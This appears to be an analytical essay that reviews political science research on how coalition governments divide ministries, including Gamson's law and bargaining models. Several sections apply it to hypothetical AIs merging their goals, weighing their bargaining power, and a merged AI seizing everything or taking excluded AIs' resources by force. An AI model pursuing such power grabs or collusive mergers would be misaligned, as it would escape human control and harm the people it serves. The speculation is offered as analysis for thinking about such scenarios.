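A formateur has to win partners and then keep them once the government takes office. In a parliamentary system, parliament can remove the government by a vote of no confidence, so an unhappy small partner may be able to bring the government down. Rasch, Forum and Bucur argue that formateurs give partners extra ministries partly to prevent this. If so, the bonus should be smaller where governments are harder to remove.

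Some countries require an absolute majority (more than half of all members of parliament) to remove a government, while others require only a majority of those voting. Rasch and colleagues find that formateurs do better where an absolute majority is needed to remove a government or to put a new one in office. Where both rules apply, the small-party bonus is about 4% smaller. They also cite studies of presidential systems in the Americas and Africa, where parliament can't remove the government and the president's party tends to get more than its share. Rounding is unlikely to explain these differences, because their baseline already accounts for the fact that posts can't be split.

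These rules rarely change within a country, so most comparisons are between countries that also differ in other ways. Two countries did change them. In Belgium before 1993, formateurs held 47% of the coalition's seats on average and got 40% of the posts. After a reform raised the threshold for removal to an absolute majority, they held 27% and got 29%. But formateurs had also become much smaller, and on the conventional regression line, any party with 27% of the seats gets about 28% of the posts. Only the earlier shortfall, about four points below that line, suggests that the old rule reduced their share of posts.

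Israel is a better case. From 1948 to 1996, when a simple majority could remove the government, formateurs got 66% of the posts for 69% of the seats. Israel then required an absolute majority and introduced direct elections for prime minister, and formateurs got 52% of the posts for 39% of the seats. Direct election may itself have strengthened them, but after it ended in 2003 they still got 54% of the posts for 47% of the seats.

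It is also unclear how widely the bonus holds. Bormann, Golder and Jang (2025) studied postwar parliamentary democracies around the world, interwar European democracies and governments within India. They conclude that postwar Western Europe is not representative and that prime ministers' parties are rarely at a disadvantage elsewhere. The prime minister's party is usually the largest. If it gets its full share, its partners can't all get more than theirs, although a very small partner could still get more if a middle-sized one got less. Warwick and Druckman's figures come from Western Europe, so the bonus they found may partly reflect how politics worked there after 1945.

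### Parties much smaller than any in the data

A side that cared about humans might have far less than 5% of the power in a merger, so it is tempting to extend the cabinet results to much smaller shares. The two regression methods already described give very different answers. For a party with seat share s, the conventional line gives a portfolio share of 0.07 + 0.80s. For two partners, the log-ratio method with a slope of 0.71 and no intercept gives a portfolio share p that satisfies

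p / (1 − p) = (s / (1 − s))^0.71

A party with 1% of the seats has 1/99 as many as its partner. Raising 1/99 to the power 0.71 gives 0.038, so the party gets 0.038 ministries for each one its partner gets, or 3.7% of the total.

| Seat share | Conventional line | Log-ratio method |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 17% |
| 5% | 11% | 11% |
| 1% | 7.8% | 3.7% |
| One in a million | 7% | 0.0055% |

The two methods agree at 5% and are close at 10%, where there are real parties to compare them with. At 5%, the log-ratio method gives 11% here, up from 9% in the earlier example, because the party now has one partner instead of two. At one in a million, the conventional line gives over a thousand times as much as the log-ratio method, because its intercept gives every party at least 7%, however small. That is one ministry in a cabinet of 14, so the intercept may largely reflect that a governing party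 almost always has at least one post.

The log-ratio method is the more sensible of the two for very small shares because it fits real cabinets better and gives nothing to a party with no seats. Its estimates for such shares are still unreliable because they depend heavily on the slope, which is between 0.58 and 0.84 for about two-thirds of governments. For a party with 10% of the seats, those two slopes give 22% and 14% of the ministries. For a party with one seat in a million, they give 0.033% and 0.0009%, which differ by a factor of 36.

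The bonus can look large or small depending on whether it is measured as a multiple of the party's proportional share or in percentage points. With a slope of 0.71, a party with 10% of the seats gets 1.7 times its proportional share, or about seven extra percentage points. A party with one seat in a million gets 55 times its proportional share, but that adds only about five thousandths of a percentage point.

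More cabinet data would not show what share of cabinet posts a tiny party would get. A single seat in Germany's current coalition is 0.3% of the coalition's total, and a party could hold a millionth of the seats only in a coalition with at least a million. The smallest parties in Browne and Franklin's data had about 1%. Below that, predictions depend on which curve a researcher fits to data on much larger parties.

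### Dividing something with no smallest unit

Two AIs could divide resources such as energy or computing time in almost any proportion, because the units are so small. A weight in a merged utility function can likewise be any number between 0 and 1. A weak AI would therefore gain nothing from rounding, because its partner could offer it a thousandth or a millionth, unlike a political party that must offer a whole ministry or none. A weak AI might still refuse to join for less than some minimum, but then its gain would come from being able to refuse.

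If merging AIs divided stars by number, the weaker one might get more stars but worse ones, just as a small party may get an extra minor ministry. A weight on an AI's goals multiplies everything it values, so a larger weight can't be made up of less valuable items in this way. The salience-weighted results are therefore closer than simple counts to what a merger would divide, and they show a smaller bonus for small parties in Western Europe and almost none in France.

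Bargaining power can give small parties a bonus even when what is being shared doesn't come in whole units. In Cox's model, for example, everyone the majority depends on gets a place in the talks, which implies a small-party bonus. A weak AI could gain in the same way if the others needed it. An AI with a millionth of the power would rarely be needed, unless it controlled something the others couldn't replace.

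The effect of uncertainty could also apply to merging AIs, since any two sides can agree to split a divisible resource in proportion to power. But AIs that could predict each other well, as in Alexander's story, would need a focal point less. Falcó-Gimeno and Indridason's theory then implies that whichever side had more bargaining power would use it. Small parties in cabinets often have more bargaining power than their size suggests, but in a merger between two AIs, the larger one could easily have the advantage.

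Keeping partners loyal would matter much less in Dai's merger than in a coalition government, because the original AIs can't bring the successor down later. If formateurs give a partner extra ministries because it can still leave, a strong AI would have no such reason to give a weak AI extra weight once the merger was complete. The weak AI would have to secure its weight beforehand, while it could still refuse to merge.

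## What bargaining models predict

A small party can bargain with the votes a coalition needs, much as a weak AI can bargain if it is able to refuse a merger. The standard mathematical models of how much such a party can get for its votes imply that Gamson's law should fail, so the close match between parties' shares of seats and ministries puzzled theorists.

In the earlier example of a parliament, two large parties have 45 seats each, a small one has 10, and any two of them together have the 51 seats needed for a majority. If one of the large parties governs with the small one, under Gamson's law the large party gets 82% of the ministries and the small party gets 18%.

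The small party has good reason to turn that down. The other large party would otherwise go into opposition with no ministries, so it would gain by offering the small party 30% of them and keeping 70%. The first large party could then offer 40%. Both can make these offers because a majority of 55 seats controls the whole cabinet, just as a majority of 90 does, so the small party's ten seats are worth as much to either of them as 45 would be.

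Carroll and Cox (2007) point out in *The Logic of Gamson's Law* that modern bargaining models predict that a party's number of seats has no further effect on its share of cabinet posts once researchers control for which majorities each party can complete, and perhaps for which party leads the talks.

### One party proposes and the others vote

The standard model comes from *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989). A lottery picks one party to propose a division of the ministries, and parliament votes on the proposal without amendments. These steps repeat until a majority accepts a proposal. Each party cares only about its own share.

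Suppose that each of the three parties has a one-third chance of proposing and that delay doesn't reduce the amount to be divided. If a proposal fails, the next round starts with the same chances, so each party can expect an equal share from it, 1/3. A party will therefore accept any offer of at least 1/3 and reject anything less. The proposer needs only one partner to reach 51 seats, so it offers one party 1/3 and the other nothing, and keeps 2/3.

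We can check that these numbers are consistent. A party proposes one time in three and then gets 2/3. Two times in three another party proposes and picks it as the partner half the time, so it also has a one-third chance of getting 1/3. Its expected share is

1/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/3

which is the share we assumed each party would expect.

Seats matter in this calculation only because they determine which parties can form a majority. A large party that proposes to the small one keeps 67% and gives it 33%. If the small party wins the lottery to propose, it keeps 67% and gives 33% to a partner with more than four times as many seats.

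The small party would not settle for less than a third. Suppose everyone expected it to accept 20%, while each large party held out for 40%. Both large parties would then choose the small party as their partner every time. It would get 20% in the two-thirds of cases where a large party proposed and 60% in the one-third where it made the proposal, for an average of 33%, so it would not accept 20%. Demanding less than the large parties makes the small party a more popular partner, which raises the share it can expect, until it demands as much as they do.

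The split is the same even if the chance of proposing depends on seats and the small party proposes only 10% of the time. The large parties then have to pick it as their partner eight times out of nine, which brings its expected share back up to a third. *Gamson's Law versus Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory* (Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli, 2004) reports almost the same picking rate, 90%, for blocs of 45, 45 and 9 votes.

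Impatience makes the split more unequal. If a share of the cabinet is worth only δ times as much when it comes one round later, a partner will accept δ/3 and the proposer keeps 1 − δ/3. With δ at 0.9, the proposer keeps 70%. More patient partners demand a larger share, but even with perfect patience (δ = 1), the proposer gets twice as much as its partner.

All of this assumes stationarity, which means that a party facing the same situation acts the same way, whatever happened earlier. Baron and Ferejohn prove that without this assumption, any division can be an equilibrium in a legislature of five or more members who are patient enough. Five members are patient enough if a round of delay reduces the prize's value by less than an eighth. For example, the members might all expect one another to propose a proportional division. If someone proposes anything else, the others vote it down and leave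 that member out of the next proposal. Such strategies require everyone to keep track of who deviated, which might be easier for AIs with complete records than for politicians. The two-thirds share is therefore a less secure prediction for AIs than the simple calculation suggests.

With stationarity, the prediction is much more definite. In the simple version, every government has the same cabinet to divide, but some coalitions might achieve more than others. Evdokimov (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining*, proves that even when coalitions differ in this way, three players under majority rule still have only one possible set of expected payoffs, provided that they always agree at once. He applies a more general version to cabinets in which parties have different kinds of ministerial expertise. If a party becomes more useful to every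 coalition it could join, its expected payoff rises, but by no more than the value it adds.

### Parties make demands

In Morelli's *Demand Competition and Policy Compromise in Legislative Bargaining* (1999), the parties take turns naming the share they want. A party can complete a majority with earlier speakers, if the numbers allow, by taking whatever their demands leave. If all the parties have spoken and no majority has formed, the demands lapse and the process starts again.

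Suppose a large party speaks first and demands 60% of the cabinet. The small party, speaking second, could join it and take the remaining 40%, but it does better by demanding 59%. The other large party can then get 40% by joining the first speaker or 41% by joining the small party, so it joins the small party and the first speaker gets nothing. The same undercutting works against any opening demand above 50%. If the first speaker asks for exactly half, the second can take the other half at once and gains nothing by undercutting. The two therefore split the cabinet evenly, whichever parties they are.

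The table compares the three predictions. The party named first is the one that proposes or makes the first demand.

| Government | Gamson's law | Baron and Ferejohn | Morelli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large party and small party | 82–18 | 67–33 | 50–50 |
| Small party and large party | 18–82 | 67–33 | 50–50 |
| Large party and large party | 50–50 | 67–33 | 50–50 |

The theories also differ on which parties enter government. In Gamson's theory, a large party always chooses the small one as its partner, because the small party would take the smallest share of the cabinet. In Morelli's model, a large party doesn't care which of the others it governs with, since each would take half the cabinet.

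Martin and Vanberg's log-ratio estimate implies that a party with ten seats and a single partner with 45 gets about 26% of the ministries on average. This is more than the 18% under Gamson's law but less than either bargaining model predicts. The average covers parliaments with many different bargaining situations, so it doesn't test the models directly. Cutler and colleagues (2016), in *Cabinet Formation and Portfolio Distribution in European Multiparty Systems*, conclude that bargaining models help predict which parties govern, although the governing parties still divide the ministries roughly in proportion to seats.

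### How bargaining weight differs from seats

Theorists define parties' bargaining weights as the smallest whole numbers that allow the same majorities as their seats do. In the parliament of 45, 45 and 10 seats, each party has a weight of 1, and a government needs a total weight of 2. The weights are the same in parliaments of 49, 49 and 2 seats, or of 34, 33 and 33, because any two parties can also form a majority in those.

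A party's weight can change even when its number of seats does not. If one of the large parties splits into three parties of 15 seats each, the remaining large party can govern with any one of the four others, but those four can govern without it only if they all join together. The weights become 3 for the large party and 1 for each of the others, whether it has 10 seats or 15, and a government needs 4.

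In a government with the large party, the ten-seat party has a quarter of the bargaining weight, down from half, so demand bargaining gives it 25% of the ministries. Under Baron and Ferejohn's rules, if each party's chance of proposing follows its weight, each of the four smaller parties expects one-seventh of the cabinet, so the large party would give its partner 14% and keep 86%. Gamson's law predicts 18%, which falls between the two models' predictions, so it is hard to tell from a cabinet like this one whether seats or bargaining weight matters.

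Shares are not always proportional to weights. Morelli stated that each party in the winning coalition gets a share in proportion to its weight, but *Demand Commitment in Legislative Bargaining* (2007) argues that this does not hold in general. *Demand Bargaining and Proportional Payoffs in Legislatures* proves that shares are proportional when parties make their demands in order of weight, heaviest first, in a class of games that includes both parliaments described here. Montero finds that expected shares match weights only under a condition on the supply of and demand for coalition partners, and that the mismatch can be large in small parliaments. The undercutting argument directly establishes the even split among three equally powerful parties, so that result doesn't depend on these disputes.

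### When a weak AI would be decisive

In these models, a small party gets a large share because parliament has a majority threshold. In a 100-seat parliament, a group of parties with 51 seats gets the whole cabinet, while a group with 50 gets nothing. The results would apply to AIs only if they faced a similar threshold. For example, a merged AI with more than half of all the power might be able to defeat everyone else and take everything.

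Suppose three AIs have 45%, 45% and 10% of the power, and they bargain by Baron and Ferejohn's rules, with equal chances of proposing and no penalty for delay. The weak AI's prospects then depend on what share of the power must back a merger.

| Power needed | Mergers that are large enough | Weak AI's expected share |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | Any two AIs | One third |
| 60% | Both strong AIs, with or without the weak one | Nothing |
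| 95% | All three together | One third |

The weak AI has 10% of the power in every row, but it can expect either much more than that or nothing. A threshold helps it only if the others can't reach the threshold without it.

In the earlier example, the three AIs have 5%, 38% and 57% of the power. The weakest would get nothing from a 51% threshold, because the strongest could meet it alone.

AIs might also face no threshold. If each could defend what it already had, adding an AI with 10% of the power would only make the merger somewhat stronger. The models also assume that parties get nothing until they agree, whereas AIs that failed to merge would still have their own resources. A weak AI that could safely keep its 10% would have no reason to accept a deal worth less to it than that, but it would also have no special power to demand a third.

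### A deal made before the election

Carroll and Cox recover proportionality by letting parties start bargaining before the election. Parties can sign a pact to govern together if they win a majority, and the pact fixes how they will divide the ministries. They then decide how much effort to put into the campaign. If the allies fail to win a majority, the pact lapses and ordinary bargaining follows.

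The pact contains a number between 0 and 1, written α (alpha), which sets how closely ministries will follow seats:

portfolio share = α × seat share + (1 − α) × bargained share

The bargained share is what the party would get in that government without a pact. If α is 0, the pact doesn't change the division, and if α is 1, the allies follow Gamson's law exactly. If the bargained share is Morelli's even split, a party with 45 seats and a partner with ten get 66% and 34% when α is 0.5, and 79% and 21% when α is 0.9.

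A party that already knew it would win only ten seats would have little reason to accept a high α, because it could get half the cabinet by bargaining afterwards. But before the election, the allies don't know how many seats each will win, and they need each other to campaign hard. Each ally's campaign makes a joint majority more likely, which benefits both, but a party that counts only its own gain will campaign too little. Tying ministries to seats gives it another reason to campaign hard.

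Carroll and Cox work through an example with two equally strong allies and one rival. When α is 0, the allies have a 50% chance of winning a majority. When it is 0.9, each ally puts in more than twice as much effort, the rival cuts back, and the allies' chance rises to 69%. After subtracting campaign costs, each ally's expected payoff rises from 0.230 to 0.254, where the whole cabinet is worth 1. The payoff is the same to three decimal places for every α they list from 0.80 to 1, so the example supports a strong link between seats and ministries, but not exact proportion in particular.

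The argument depends on the parties keeping their promise after the election, when one of them may be able to get more by breaking it. Carroll and Cox reply that parties trade votes with each other all the time, so a party that broke its word would lose future deals. Their example is Portugal's AD coalition, which formed before the elections of 1979 and 1980. Its members announced that they would campaign and govern together, and after winning they divided the ministries in proportion to seats.

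Carroll and Cox tested the theory on 47 majority coalitions in 27 democracies between 1997 and 2005. In governments without a public pact, each extra percentage point of seat share went with about half a point more of the ministries, and each extra point of bargaining weight went with nearly 0.4 of a point more. In governments with a public pact, the figures were 0.96 for seats and close to zero for bargaining weight. If a 45-seat party leads a government with a ten-seat party as its only partner, their equation gives the smaller party about 30% of the ministries without a pact and 21% with one.

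This is good evidence that governments with pacts tend to divide ministries more proportionally. The pattern also appears within France, Germany and Italy, so it isn't only a difference between countries. But parties that trust each other may be more likely both to sign pacts and to share ministries in proportion to their size, so comparing governments with and without pacts can't fully separate the effect of pacts from the effect of trust.

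Public pacts are also too rare to explain most of Gamson's law. In Western Europe between 1945 and 2000, only 40 of the 683 parties in majority coalitions had a public pact with all their partners, and a party's share of seats still strongly affected its share of ministries in the other governments. Carroll and Cox suggest that some of those governments rested on unannounced pacts, which is plausible but hard to check.

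AIs could be in a similar position if they agreed on the terms of a merger while they were still growing and didn't know which would become the strongest. To choose weights in proportion to power, they would also need a reason to reward each other's growth, such as a shared rival that they could defeat only if both became stronger. Carroll and Cox show that parties would form pacts even if campaigns had no effect on elections, because a pact improves their chance of governing, but the parties would then have no need to reward each other for winning seats. If the AIs grew mainly by taking resources from each other, a promise of weight in proportion to power would encourage them to fight.

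Keeping the promise might also be harder for AIs. A party that cheats its ally this year may need that ally's votes next year, but AIs that merge completely do so only once. When they merged, the stronger AI could insist on better terms than it had promised without losing any later deals. The AIs would need some other way to make the promise binding, perhaps by handing control of their resources to a jointly built system before either gained an advantage.

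### Members who can leave their party

The models so far treat each party as a single player. Cox drops that assumption in *Nonunitary Parties, Government Formation, and Gamson's Law*. In his model, coalition talks must include pivotal parties and any group of rebels within a party that could cost the coalition its majority.

A simplified calculation, not Cox's own, shows how this can make seat shares matter again. A 45-seat party and a ten-seat party govern together with 55 seats and need 51, so they lose their majority if any five members leave. The large party contains nine groups of five and the small party contains two. If every group can demand the same share of the ministries for staying, the parties divide them nine to two, or 82% and 18%, which is the split Gamson's law predicts.

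A small-party bonus, which Cox's model also implies, can arise in the same way. Suppose that each party's leadership can also withdraw the whole party, and so counts as one more player who receives the same share as the others. The extra player raises the small party's count by half, from two to three, but the large party's by only a ninth, from nine to ten. The division becomes ten to three, or 77% and 23%.

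The model departs from an even split because it assumes that members can leave. If both parties had perfect discipline, neither leadership would have to satisfy groups within its party, and the two parties would split the ministries evenly. A small party therefore does worse when its large partner is divided, because the large party has to satisfy many of its own members with ministries that could otherwise go to the small party.

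Cox's theory predicts that parties' shares of ministries will match their shares of seats more closely where the electoral rules focus on individual candidates, presumably because members who win votes under their own names depend less on their leaders and can rebel more easily. An ordinary fairness norm does not obviously predict this difference. Cox finds support for the prediction in the data, and his model also fits better than the equation researchers have used since Browne and Franklin.

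An AI would resemble such a party if it consisted of subagents that had goals of their own and could leave, taking some of its power with them. A thousand copies of a paperclip AI that all want the same paperclips have nothing to gain by threatening each other, however much hardware each controls, so they would bargain as one player. Legislators, by contrast, want ministries for themselves or their own faction. In Alexander's story each AI has a single goal, so Cox's argument gives no reason to expect proportional weights there.

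Even if the AIs did have subagents with different goals, a few rebels would matter only if the merger needed nearly all the subagents. Five rebels matter in the example because the government has only four seats to spare. A government of the two large parties would have 90 seats, so 40 members would have to leave before it lost its majority. Similarly, a merger with far more power than it needed could let a few dissatisfied subagents go.

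### Similar parties competing to lead

In Baron and Ferejohn's model, a party has the proposer's advantage only because a lottery picked it. In *A Model of Endogenous Government Formation*, Bassi (2013) has the parties negotiate over both who governs and who becomes the formateur. Bassi finds that parties with similar preferences over ministries then divide them in proportion to their seats.

Competition between parties could remove the formateur's advantage. If leading a government brings 67% of the ministries and joining one brings 33%, every party will want to lead. A party can improve its chances of leading by promising its partner more, and the promises will rise until leading is worth no more than joining. In the parliament of 45, 45 and 10, however, this process would end at an even split. Competition explains why the formateur gets no special reward, but a split of 82 to 18 requires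 some further connection between seats and the outcome.

Similar preferences matter because parties that want different things can trade. A farmers' party might give up two other ministries to get agriculture, and its share of the ministries would then depend on its tastes as well as its strength. If all the parties rank the ministries alike, they gain nothing from such trades, and the number and value of the posts they get better reflect their strength.

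AIs with very different goals could still have similar preferences over resources. A paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI would both want metal and energy. An AI that cared about humans might be different, because it could value the Earth far more than any other planet. The others might ask for little beyond its claims elsewhere in return for the Earth, or they might demand a lot because they knew how much it wanted the Earth. Bassi's proportional result would not apply to either deal.

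The AIs would also need an open contest over who set the terms. If one of them controlled the only hardware on which the successor could run, it might be able to make the others a take-it-or-leave-it offer. It would then have an advantage like the proposer's in Baron and Ferejohn's model, and the others could not remove it by promising better terms.

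## Pivotal, proposing and excluded parties in real governments

Baron and Ferejohn's model predicts that the party proposing a government (the formateur) keeps far more than its share of the ministries and gives its partners the rest according to their bargaining weight. Researchers test this on real cabinets by checking whether bargaining weight or formateur status still predicts ministries after controlling for seats. They disagree on the answer, largely because they measure bargaining weight and formateur status differently.

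### A bonus for the formateur

The best-known evidence for the bargaining models comes from Ansolabehere, Snyder and colleagues (2003), in *Voting Weights and Formateur Advantages in the Formation of Coalition Governments*, the working paper behind their 2005 article of the same name. They calculated bargaining weights for parliaments in Australia and 13 European countries between 1946 and 2001, and fitted this equation to 682 cases of a party in government:

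portfolio share = 0.07 + 1.12 × share of bargaining weight + 0.15 if the party is the formateur

A party's share of bargaining weight is its share of the total for the whole parliament, including the opposition. The average cabinet had 15 posts, so the formateur's bonus of 0.15 meant about two more ministries than another governing party with the same bargaining weight. The bonus rises to 0.25 if the post of prime minister counts as three ordinary ministries.

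For these parliaments, the simplest version of Baron and Ferejohn's model predicts a slope of 1 and a formateur bonus of about 0.45. Morelli's demand bargaining model predicts a slope of 2 and no bonus. The estimated slope is close to the one Baron and Ferejohn's model predicts, but the estimated bonus is only a third of the size it predicts. On this evidence, leading the negotiations helps a party, but formateurs give away much more than they would need to under that model.

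Ansolabehere and colleagues also looked separately at 36 coalitions in parliaments where three parties had equal bargaining weight. The formateur got 63% of the ministries on average, close to the 67% that Baron and Ferejohn predict and well above an even split. But the two large parties held 44% and 39% of the seats on average, and the small one 12%. If the parties had divided ministries in proportion to seats, a large formateur would have got about half the cabinet when it governed with the other large party and more than three-quarters when it governed with the small one. The 63% average is therefore evidence against an even split, but not against Gamson's law as political scientists usually measure it.

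The largest party led 26 of these 36 coalitions, the second largest led nine and the smallest led one. If each party had been equally likely to propose, the smallest would have led about 12. Even a small party that other parties need may therefore have very little chance of getting a formateur's bonus.

### Why other researchers find no bonus

The size of the bonus depends on what the regression uses to measure a party's strength. Ansolabehere and colleagues published the comparison themselves:

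| Measure of a party's strength | Formateur bonus | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all bargaining weight in parliament | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Share of all seats in parliament | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| Share of the governing parties' seats | 0.01 | 0.87 |

About half of the bonus disappears when seats replace bargaining weight, and nearly all the rest disappears when the opposition's seats are left out of the total. Ansolabehere and colleagues regard the bottom two rows as mistakes, because bargaining theory is about the majorities a party can complete in the whole parliament. If seats are only a rough stand-in for bargaining weight, using them will understate the formateur's gain.

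The same table supports the opposite reading. Formateurs are usually large parties, and a large party and a small one often have the same bargaining weight. If parties divide ministries by seats, a regression that leaves seats out will make the large party's extra ministries look like an effect of being formateur. Each party's share of the governing parties' seats, the measure that Ansolabehere and colleagues reject, also fits the division of ministries best. Part of that better fit comes from the arithmetic, since these shares add up to 100%, just as shares of ministries do, but it is hard to see why the wrong measure of strength would predict the division so well.

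To check that they were not just measuring size, Ansolabehere and colleagues dropped every coalition led by the largest party in parliament. The bonus was still 0.14. But the second-largest party may also lead a government of much smaller partners, so the check doesn't fully separate the effect of leading from the effect of being large.

Warwick and Druckman (2006) used seats and reached the opposite conclusion. As Cutler and colleagues report, they found that parties' bargaining strength distorted a proportional division only slightly, and that being formateur brought a party few extra ministries. Laver, de Marchi and Mutlu replicated this in *Negotiation in Legislatures over Government Formation* (2011), but they also objected to how researchers identify formateurs. For all but one of 250 formateurs, the datasets record the party of the eventual prime minister as the formateur. A formateur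 therefore holds the prime minister's post almost by definition, and that post is one of the ministries the regression is used to predict. When Laver and colleagues corrected for this, the formateur's bonus disappeared.

By a rough calculation, counting the post of prime minister could account for much of the formateur's measured bonus. In a cabinet of 15, that post is 6.7% of the total. Even if the parties divided the other 14 posts with no favour to anyone, the formateur would appear to have a bonus of about 0.07, nearly half of the 0.15 that Ansolabehere and colleagues found. If the post counts triple, it makes up 17.6% of the total, which is about two-thirds of the 0.25 bonus. But the premiership is the most valuable post in the cabinet, and when a party wins it by leading the talks, leaving it out of the count could hide the main reward for proposing.

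The datasets also omit parties that tried and failed to form a government. Belgium needed seven proposals and more than 106 days to form a government after its 1979 election, according to work by Sona Golder that Cutler and colleagues cite. If the data include only the successful attempt, researchers cannot tell whether proposing a government gains a party ministries or whether a party already in a strong position gets both the premiership and the ministries.

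Bormann, Golder and Jang (2025), in *Is there a Prime Ministerial Party Advantage in Portfolio Allocation*, show how much depends on these choices. In 14 Western European countries, they find that the prime minister's party gets about two percentage points less than another party with the same share of the coalition's seats. When they replace seats with a measure of bargaining power, it gets ten points more. They also find an advantage in these countries when they use both measures and jointly estimate which party gets the premiership and how the ministries are divided. It is therefore uncertain whether the formateur in Western Europe gets a bonus or a penalty, but the link between seats and ministries holds under all these changes.

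### Who gets in and what they get

All these regressions leave out opposition parties, which get no ministries. That suits Gamson's law, which covers only governing parties, but it makes the regressions a less fair test of bargaining models, which also predict who will govern. For example, *Legislative Bargaining under Weighted Voting* (Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere, 2005) finds that a party's expected share before a coalition forms, counting the times it is left out, is generally proportional to its bargaining weight.

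Cutler and colleagues therefore included the opposition. Their data cover 16 countries since 1945, excluding parliaments in which one party had a majority. They use a two-part model to jointly estimate the chance that a party gets no ministries and its share of the ministries if it gets any. Both parts use the party's share of parliamentary seats and its share of bargaining weight.

Because Italy alone supplied about 22% of the cases, the researchers repeated the analysis on 1,000 random samples, giving parties from cabinets with many parties a lower chance of selection. They fitted the model to 80% of each sample and tested it on the rest.

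Bargaining weight predicted which parties entered government better than seats did, but seats were much better at predicting how many ministries a party then got. In the part of the model that deals with ministries, the coefficient was 5.43 for seats and 1.32 for bargaining weight. Cutler and colleagues overstate their result when they write that bargaining weight does not predict the division of ministries at all. Its effect is in line with the modest effects of bargaining power found by Carroll and Cox and by Falcó-Gimeno and Indridason.

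The difference is easiest to see in a parliament that Cutler and colleagues use to explain bargaining weights, with parties of 43, 35, 8, 8 and 6 seats. The largest party can form a majority with any one of the next three, but those three can form a majority without it only if they all join. These four parties therefore have bargaining weights of 3, 1, 1 and 1. The party with six seats is never pivotal, so its weight is 0.

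A party's expected share of the ministries is its chance of entering government multiplied by the share it would get if it entered:

expected share = chance of inclusion × share if included

The table applies this to the five parties as an illustration, using the average coefficients from Cutler and colleagues' model. It is not a forecast they made.

| Party | Bargaining weight | Chance of inclusion | Share if included | Expected share |
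|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 seats | 3 | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| 35 seats | 1 | 51% | 50% | 25% |
| 8 seats (each of two) | 1 | 32% | 18% | 5.9% |
| 6 seats | 0 | 15% | 14% | 2.0% |

The parties with 35 and 8 seats have the same bargaining weight, so they would fare the same in a pure bargaining model. In the table, the larger one gets nearly three times as many ministries when it governs. The parties with 8 and 6 seats are almost the same size, but the one with 8 is pivotal and is more than twice as likely to govern. Its expected share is almost three times as large, mostly because it governs more often.

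These figures are rough. The model treats each party separately, so the expected shares add up to 102%, and its predictions of a party's share of ministries are typically off by about 16 percentage points. It also gives a party that no coalition needs for a majority a 15% chance of governing, although the standard bargaining models predict that such a party never governs. Real governments sometimes include partners they don't need.

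The results also depend on the number of pivotal parties. In parliaments with about eight or fewer, bargaining weight matters far more than seats for getting into government. Above that number, seats matter slightly more than bargaining weight. Cutler and colleagues conclude that bargaining weight no longer predicts membership in parliaments with more pivotal parties, but its coefficient falls by only about half and stays well above zero. Politicians may lose track of who is pivotal when there are many parties, because listing every possible majority takes much longer. AIs could probably do that calculation easily, so parliaments with fewer pivotal parties are the better comparison.

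### A weak AI inside or outside the merger

The earlier estimate that a weak AI with 5% of the power would get a weight of about 0.09 assumed that it was already part of the merger. If it had only a 15% chance of joining, like the party with six seats, its expected weight would be 0.15 × 0.09, or a little over 0.01. Nobody knows the real chance for an AI, but a small-party bonus would be worth little to a side that usually gets left out.

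A weak AI that the others need is better placed. The cabinet data suggest that its main advantage would be getting into the merger, and that its weight there would still be roughly in line with its power. A pivotal AI with 5% of the power might then expect a weight of about 0.09, rather than the third or half that some bargaining models predict.

AIs might not divide things this way. Cutler and colleagues suggest that parties divide ministries in proportion to seats because their leaders are busy bargaining over a joint policy programme. Coalition talks have lasted 86 days on average in the Netherlands and 61 in Belgium, and press reports suggest that leaders spend most of that time on the programme and divide the ministries afterwards. A pivotal party may use its power to get the policies it wants and then accept a proportional share of posts. In a merged utility function, the weights largely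 determine the policy, so an AI would have no separate programme to bargain over and might push for a larger weight instead.

Exclusion may also have different consequences for an AI than for a party. An opposition party keeps its seats, can vote against the government and may govern after the next election. An AI left out of a merger might keep its own resources, and a weight of zero in the merged AI's goals would then overstate its loss. But if the merged AI took those resources by force, exclusion would be permanent and much worse than a term in opposition.

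### Presidents and governments outside Western Europe

In a presidential system, voters elect the president directly for a fixed term, and parliament can't remove the government. The president is always the formateur. *Gamson going global* (Chaisty and Power, 2024) compares presidential systems with parliamentary and semi-presidential ones. Semi-presidential systems have both an elected president and a government that parliament can remove. The data cover coalitions in 97 countries from 1966 to 2019, with one observation per country per year.

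| System | Observations | Formateur's party got more than its seat share | Correlation between its seats and posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary | 697 | 35.7% | 0.74 |
| Semi-presidential | 478 | 43.7% | 0.62 |
| Presidential | 376 | 82.4% | 0.60 |

Presidents' parties were more than twice as likely as prime ministers' parties to get more than their proportional share of cabinet posts. They were also more likely to be overrepresented in the most prestigious ministries, such as finance and defence, so they were not giving up important posts to get more minor ones. A president's advantage varies with the powers of the office. Chaisty and Power cite Silva (2023), who found that cabinets were less proportional where presidents had more power over legislation.

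A cabinet that lasts four years counts about four times, so the data contain far fewer separate bargains than observations. Countries with presidents also differ from other countries in many other ways. But the pattern fits Rasch and colleagues' explanation for parliamentary systems, where formateurs do better if parliament can't easily remove them. Only about 20% of the parliamentary governments that Rasch and colleagues studied gave the formateur more posts than the most proportional whole-number division would have.

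Proportionality is also weaker in parliamentary systems outside Europe. Chaisty and Power find that the correlation between the formateur's seats and posts is 0.86 in Europe, 0.76 in the Asia-Pacific region and 0.73 in the Middle East. It is slightly negative in sub-Saharan Africa and the Americas, but those figures rest on only 28 and 12 observations. Where the correlation is lower, seats predict the formateur's posts less well, but small partners don't necessarily lose.

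Bormann and colleagues' regressions give a better idea of who gains and loses. The table applies their simplest equations to an imaginary three-party cabinet. The prime minister's party has 60% of the coalition's seats, and its partners have 30% and 10%.

| Governments | Cabinets | Prime minister's party (60%) | Middle partner (30%) | Small partner (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Western European countries since 1945 | 344 | 54% | 31% | 14% |
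| Other democracies since 1945 | 476 | 59% | 28% | 11% |
| Europe, 1919–1939 | 285 | 56% | 26% | 15% |
| Indian states | 111 | 61% | 27% | 11% |

All four groups have governments that parliament can remove. Outside postwar Western Europe, the prime minister's party gets 6 to 13 percentage points more of the ministries than another party of the same size would. But it can still get less than its proportional share. In interwar Europe, where this advantage was largest, a prime minister's party with 60% of the seats got only about 56% of the ministries.

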